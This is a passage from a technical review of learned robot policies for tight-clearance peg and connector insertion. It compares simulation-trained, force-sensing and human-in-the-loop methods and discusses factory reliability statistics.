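Assembly tests precision directly because the clearance can change while everything else stays the same. Meng and colleagues made metal pegs in five shapes and three clearances. A robot arm had to pick up each peg from a random place in a 5 by 5 cm area and push it into a fixed hole. The robot made 15 attempts with each method for every combination of shape and clearance, and the table gives totals across the five shapes.

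| method | 1.5 mm | 0.25 mm | 0.05 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation of human demonstrations | 57 of 75 (76%) | 18 of 75 (24%) | 0 of 75 |
| practice on the robot, without touch | 73 of 75 (97%) | 59 of 75 (79%) | 39 of 75 (52%) |
| practice on the robot, with touch | 73 of 75 (97%) | 71 of 75 (95%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |

(The paper's text gives 79% for both practising methods at 0.25 mm, but its counts for the five shapes add up to 95% for the one with touch.)

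All three methods learned on the real robot, so the failures in the table show how hard tight insertion is even without simulator errors.

If random aiming error alone explained the 97% success rate at 1.5 mm, the earlier tolerance calculation would predict about 10% at 0.25 mm and 0.4% at 0.05 mm. The practising policies did far better, so most of their tight insertions must have depended on corrections made during the attempt.

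The methods differed in their training data as well as in how they learned. All of them approached the hole with a policy trained to imitate 100 demonstrations per shape. Two of them then trained on the insertion itself for about 4,000 control steps, with a person taking over whenever the robot got stuck. This gave them extra data, including failures and recoveries that good demonstrations lack. Meng and colleagues report that imitation failed at tight clearances because hard contact shifted the peg in the gripper, and the policy had never learned to recover.

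Unlike the version without touch, the version with touch gave its critic the change in force and torque since the gripper closed. Its training also drew equally on examples of different grips, so that the most common grip did not dominate. The policy saw only images, so the finished robot inserted pegs without using its touch sensor. Touch in training still made the policy gentler. During insertions at 0.05 mm, swings in the contact force reached more than 50 newtons without touch in training and 20 newtons with it.

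The gain from touch at 0.25 mm clearance is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.05 mm, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 50 versus 39 about 7% of the time.

Shape mattered as well. At 0.05 mm, the full method inserted 14 of 15 triangular pegs but only 7 of 15 round ones.

### Policies trained only in simulation

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained insertion policies in a simulator and ran them on a real arm without further training. Their simulated parts could overlap, which allowed the kind of exploitation described earlier, where a peg slips through a soft rim. After each simulated attempt, a program therefore placed 1,000 points on and inside the peg and measured $d$, the greatest depth to which any of them had sunk into the other part. If $d$ was more than 1 mm, training ignored the attempt. Otherwise, it multiplied the return by

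$$1 - \tanh(d/d_0),$$

which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the overlap grows. If $d_0$ is 1 mm, for example, an attempt with 0.2 mm of overlap keeps 80% of its return and one with 0.9 mm keeps 28%.

In simulation, this raised success to 85–88%, whether or not successes with deep overlap were counted. With only one of the two rules, or neither, success stayed below 40%. The 1 mm limit alone is too loose to prevent cheating, because the holes had a clearance of only 0.5 to 0.6 mm.

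Tang and colleagues also had to deal with a steady error on the real arm. A policy's action is usually a small movement, such as 1 mm to the left, which the controller adds to the arm's present position $x_t$ to get a target. Suppose the controller pulls with 1 newton per millimetre of distance from the target, but friction holds the arm until the pull reaches 4 newtons. The target is then always 1 mm away, the pull never exceeds 1 newton, and the arm stays where it is. Tang and colleagues instead add each action to the previous target:

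$$x^{\text{target}}_{t+1} = x^{\text{target}}_t + a_t.$$

After four steps, the target is 4 mm away and the arm starts to move. On the real robot, the method left an error of about 2 mm, compared with 4.45 mm for the manufacturer's controller. However, when something blocks the peg, the target keeps moving ahead and the arm pushes harder and harder. A variant of the method therefore limits how much this effort can build up.

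In the real trials, the robot received a hole position with a random error of up to 2 mm along each axis. An error of 2 mm is several times the clearance, so the policy had to search for the hole. The robot completed 100 of 120 insertions of pegs, gears and electrical plugs, including 46 of 60 peg insertions. When it failed to get a part started, the part had almost always slipped in the gripper. Parts that started but did not go all the way in had usually wedged, meaning they tilted and locked against the walls. Tang and colleagues did not randomize the simulator's dynamics, partly because they thought doing so might reduce precision.

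*Integrating Model-based Control and RL for Sim2Real Transfer of Tight Insertion Policies* (Marougkas, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) begins with a controller that needs no training. It draws the peg towards a straight line into the hole and pushes it away from nearby walls. With exact positions, this controller inserted 99% of small simulated pegs. When the measured position of the peg could be wrong by up to 5 mm and 5 degrees, it inserted 3%.

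They then trained a network to add a correction to the controller's action:

$$a = a_{\text{controller}} + \beta\,a_{\text{learned}}.$$

Training starts with exact positions and $\beta = 0$. The measurement error and $\beta$ increase when the policy succeeds in more than 75% of attempts and decrease when it succeeds in fewer than 50%. With the largest measurement errors, the combined policy inserted 96% of the small pegs. It trained in two to three hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight to ten hours for *IndustReal*, probably because the controller already solved the easy cases.

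The 96% may overstate how well the policy handles a badly calibrated camera. The simulator drew a new measurement error at every step, and the policy had memory, so it could average the errors out. The average of 100 readings with independent errors of up to 5 mm is typically off by about 0.3 mm. But if a camera always reads 3 mm too far left, the average is still 3 mm off.

On the real robot, Marougkas and colleagues tested larger round and triangular pegs at clearances of about 2, 1 and 0.1 mm, with ten attempts for each shape and clearance. The policy succeeded in every attempt with round pegs, but with triangular pegs it succeeded only 6, 6 and 3 times, respectively. Tight clearance cannot explain every failure, since 4 of 10 attempts with triangular pegs failed even at 2 mm. A triangular peg also has to be turned to the right angle. However, triangular pegs were the easiest shape for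 Meng and colleagues, so the difficulty of a shape does not seem to carry over from one robot to another.

### Searching for the hole by force

In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) inserted parts with clearances as small as 0.02 mm, using policies trained entirely in simulation. The policy receives the gripper's speed, the gripper's position relative to the hole's estimated position, the policy's previous action and the force on the fingertips in three directions. It chooses a small movement 15 times a second, and a compliant controller carries it out.

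The reward discourages the robot from pushing before the peg is aligned. It has separate terms for the sideways error $d_{xy}$, the turning error and the remaining depth. The depth term is multiplied by $e^{-\kappa d_{xy}}$, where $\kappa$ sets how quickly the factor falls as $d_{xy}$ grows, and counts only when the turning error is small. Pressing a misaligned peg against the plate therefore earns little. In simulation, policies trained with this reward reached 98% success on a hexagonal hole. With a more common reward based on the distance to the final position, success stayed near zero unless training began with a shallower target.

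During training, the simulator also gives the policy a hole position with an error that stays fixed for the whole attempt and noise that changes at every step. The policy cannot average out the fixed error, so it has to find the hole by contact.

The next table shows the real trials at 0.02 mm, with 20 attempts for each entry.

| policy | round | hexagonal | triangular | L-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
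| position and force | 20 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| position only | 15 | 10 | 14 | 6 |

Ma and colleagues next gave the robot a hole position that was up to 3 mm wrong, which is 150 times the clearance of the hexagonal hole. The policy with force feedback succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts and the one without it in 31. This difference is in the expected direction but would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The effect of force feedback was clearer in simulation. With the hole position wrong by 2 mm along both axes, the policy with force feedback moved the peg an average of 5.0 mm closer to the true hole, compared with 2.0 mm for the policy without it.

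A force sensor alone is not enough for tight-clearance assembly. Over eight simulated tasks, Ma and colleagues compared learned policies with and without force readings against four conventional methods, including a spiral search and a controller that used the same force readings. The conventional methods succeeded in 20% to 29% of attempts, the learned policy without force in 72%, and the learned policy with force in 92%. A specialist might have tuned the conventional methods better for each hole.

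The policies also worked on parts that were not used in training. On a standard test board, five policies trained at 0.1 mm, one for each shape, completed all 20 insertions at clearances from 3 to 0.02 mm. A single policy trained on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 152 of 160 attempts (95%) on eight new tasks, including plugging in a USB connector, meshing gears and joining three connectors from electric-car batteries. Ma and colleagues chose this policy because it had transferred best in simulation. On average, policies tested on a shape they were not trained on succeeded less often, in 71% of simulated attempts, and one trained on triangular pegs succeeded in only 33% with L-shaped ones.

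In all these trials, the gripper already held the part at the start or a motion planner had picked it up. For the insertions outside the test board, a person first recorded the hole's position by guiding the arm to it. Finding the hole with a camera would add an error that the 95% figure does not include.

### What a simulator must get right

Force readings helped Ma and colleagues' policies most in situations the policies had not been trained on. In simulation, setting the force readings to zero for a policy trained on round holes lowered its success rate only from 97% to 96% on round holes, but from 75% to 41% on L-shaped holes.

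Simulated contact forces are often inaccurate, but a policy trained on them can still use real ones, probably because it mainly needs the direction of the force. If the rim of the hole pushes the peg to the left, the robot should move it to the left, whether the push is 2 newtons or 4. Ma and colleagues encourage the policy to rely on direction by multiplying the simulated force by a random factor in each attempt. In some attempts, they replace the force with zero, so that the policy also learns to manage without it.

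*TDC* (2026) divides the problem in the same way for compliance, which is how far a robot gives way when pushed. The policy learns in simulation which directions the robot should yield in. A person sets the stiffness and target force on the real robot, because these depend on the real dynamics.

Touch, force and compliance compensate for the model's inaccuracy. A camera and a simulator can bring the peg to within a few millimetres of the hole, and the robot can then use contact with the rim to locate the hole more precisely. This requires the simulator to predict which side of the peg the rim will push on, which is easier than predicting the peg's position to within 0.02 mm. The prediction can still be wrong, because simplified friction can change the direction of the simulated force. Robots can also detect contact from joint readings, as the policy of Bronars and colleagues does.

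Compliance can also help without any sensing or learning. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, trained a policy for picking up objects in a simulator with rigid bodies, then gave the real robot a compliant gripper. When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, the robot lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts, up from 36.7% with a rigid gripper. Safety stops fell from 53.3% to 16.7%.

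If the robot tries to move its gripper to a height 6 mm below the real table, a gripper with a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre presses with 120 newtons, which may trigger a stop. A gripper with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre presses with only 6 newtons, so the robot can continue.

The percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 30. If Hughes made 30 attempts with each gripper, the drop in safety stops is far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence for more lifts is weaker. Hughes tested lifting, not insertion. A soft gripper lets the rim of a hole guide a peg into line, but it holds the peg's position less accurately in free space.

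### Practising on the real robot

A policy that practises on the real robot learns from the true dynamics, so there is no reality gap to cross. The cost is robot time and human help. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called HIL-SERL, which trains a policy as follows:

1. A person operates the robot remotely for about five minutes to collect images of success and failure. A network learns from them to recognise success, and this supplies the reward.
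2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or is about to do something harmful, the person takes over briefly with a hand-held controller and then lets the robot continue.
4. Training draws half of its examples from the demonstrations and corrections and half from the robot's own attempts. The person intervenes less often as the policy improves.

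The policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each task, including inserting a memory card into a computer and fitting a car dashboard, so the true success rate on each task is very likely above 97%. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a flexible belt around pulleys took six hours.

The corrections were essential for these two tasks, as the next table shows.

| training | memory card | dashboard |
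|---|---|---|
| demonstrations, practice and corrections | 100% | 100% |
| 200 demonstrations and practice, no corrections | 48% | 0% |
| practice only | 0% | 0% |
| imitation, with as many demonstrations and corrections | 29% | 41% |

The last row suggests that the robot has to learn from its own successes and failures, as well as from human corrections, to achieve this result.

More recent systems still depend on people. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) start from a large pretrained vision-language-action model and collect one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task. They then freeze the large model and train a small network on the robot to adjust that model's actions during the few seconds that need the most precision. A person judges each attempt, can correct the robot and decides during training when the small network takes over. The training on the robot used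 15 minutes to five hours of data per task and raised success on driving a small screw from 20% to 65%.

Xu and colleagues also tried HIL-SERL on plugging in a network cable, and it failed to learn the task. They attribute the failure to the length of the task. Their robot acts 50 times a second, so an insertion takes hundreds of actions, and HIL-SERL must learn which of them mattered from a single reward at the end. Their own policy outputs ten actions at a time, so it has a tenth as many decisions to learn. The perfect scores in the original HIL-SERL trials may therefore not carry over to robots with faster control. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which builds on HIL-SERL, still begins with 20 demonstrations per task and uses live corrections during training.

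In the network cable task, the policy also learned a technique that was in none of the demonstrations. When the plug did not go in, the policy pressed and wiggled it until it did. Half of the policy's insertions were faster than every human demonstration.

Training takes a person much longer than the robot's recorded motion lasts. In Xu and colleagues' cable trials, five minutes of data on the difficult part took about 40 minutes to collect. Meng and colleagues' policies typically needed 30 minutes of supervised training before they could insert a peg without help, although the recorded steps add up to less than four minutes.

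Supervised practice time also grows with the number of tasks. At 1 to 2.5 hours each, eight connectors would take 8 to 20 hours, whereas Ma and colleagues covered eight with one policy trained in simulation. SimDist, which adds a little real data to simulated training, falls between these two approaches.

Training on the real robot still relies on one learned model, the network that recognises success. A policy can exploit that network's mistakes as it would a simulator's. Luo and colleagues report that their success detectors were usually more than 95% accurate and they collected extra examples to correct false alarms.

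### Reliability in factories

Few published figures cover hours of work on a real production line. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, report a run of 5 hours and 10 minutes in an electric motor factory. The robot inserted three cables into each motor's circuit board, with a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 mm, and soldered them. Over 108 motors, it completed 322 of 324 operations, or 99.4%. It took an average of 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers.

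The factory robot used fixed movements for work that never varies and learned policies for grasping, insertion and soldering. The insertion policy imitated 185 human demonstrations totalling less than 20 minutes. In Meng and colleagues' trials, imitation alone succeeded in only 24% of attempts at a clearance of 0.25 mm, which is only slightly smaller than the factory clearances. Cables behave differently from metal pegs, and the factory robot also had a load cell under the motor. If the cable got stuck and the force rose too high, the robot pulled it back by a random distance of 2.5 to 4 mm and tried again.

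Retrying can make a mediocre policy reliable. If each try had an independent 70% chance of success, at least one of four tries would succeed 99% of the time. The random distance probably helps make the tries independent.

Both failures occurred because the system registered a cable as fully inserted too early. Kim and colleagues had already added demonstrations to correct the opposite error, in which the system failed to detect that it had succeeded.

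At a success rate of 99.4% per cable, about 98% of motors have all three cables correctly attached. The robot, working at its average pace, would produce about 180 motors in an eight-hour shift, three of them faulty. Because only two failures occurred, the true failure rate per cable could be between about 0.1% and 2%.

Other published results vary widely:

- In *LABIT* (2026), a benchmark of industrial assembly tasks, a baseline system grasped every part because a feeder always presented the parts in the same place. Its insertions succeeded 82.3% of the time on average, but one step never worked and two others worked in 20% and 40% of attempts. Small position errors were enough to make the assembly fail.
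- In a continuous one-hour test, the policy in *Habilis-β* (2026) succeeded in 82.7% of its attempts and ran for an average of 137 seconds between human interventions.
- Xiaomi's humanoid robot succeeded in 90.2% of operations during a three-hour run at an assembly station in the company's car factory, and later reached 98%, according to Christa, in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*.
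- AgiBot reports more than 99.9% success and over 140 hours of operation on a production line, in an announcement carried by AAP. At 19 to 20 seconds per operation, 140 hours would be about 26,000 operations, with fewer than 26 failures. The company has also tried reinforcement learning on an active production line, according to The Robot Report.

These figures come from different tasks, so they do not show which method is most reliable. The announcement's performance figures also do not include the clearance, and a rate of 99.9% with several millimetres of clearance would be weak evidence of precision.

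Reaching such rates takes much more than one successful demonstration. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how Siemens engineers adapted a pretrained policy to put a bag of accessories into a cardboard package. They collected 2,535 episodes, about ten hours of data, and repeatedly retrained the policy on its own failures.

Measuring high reliability is also slow. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 consecutive successes, which would take about 48 hours at the pace of the motor line. Ma and colleagues made 20 attempts with each connector, and even 20 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 86%.
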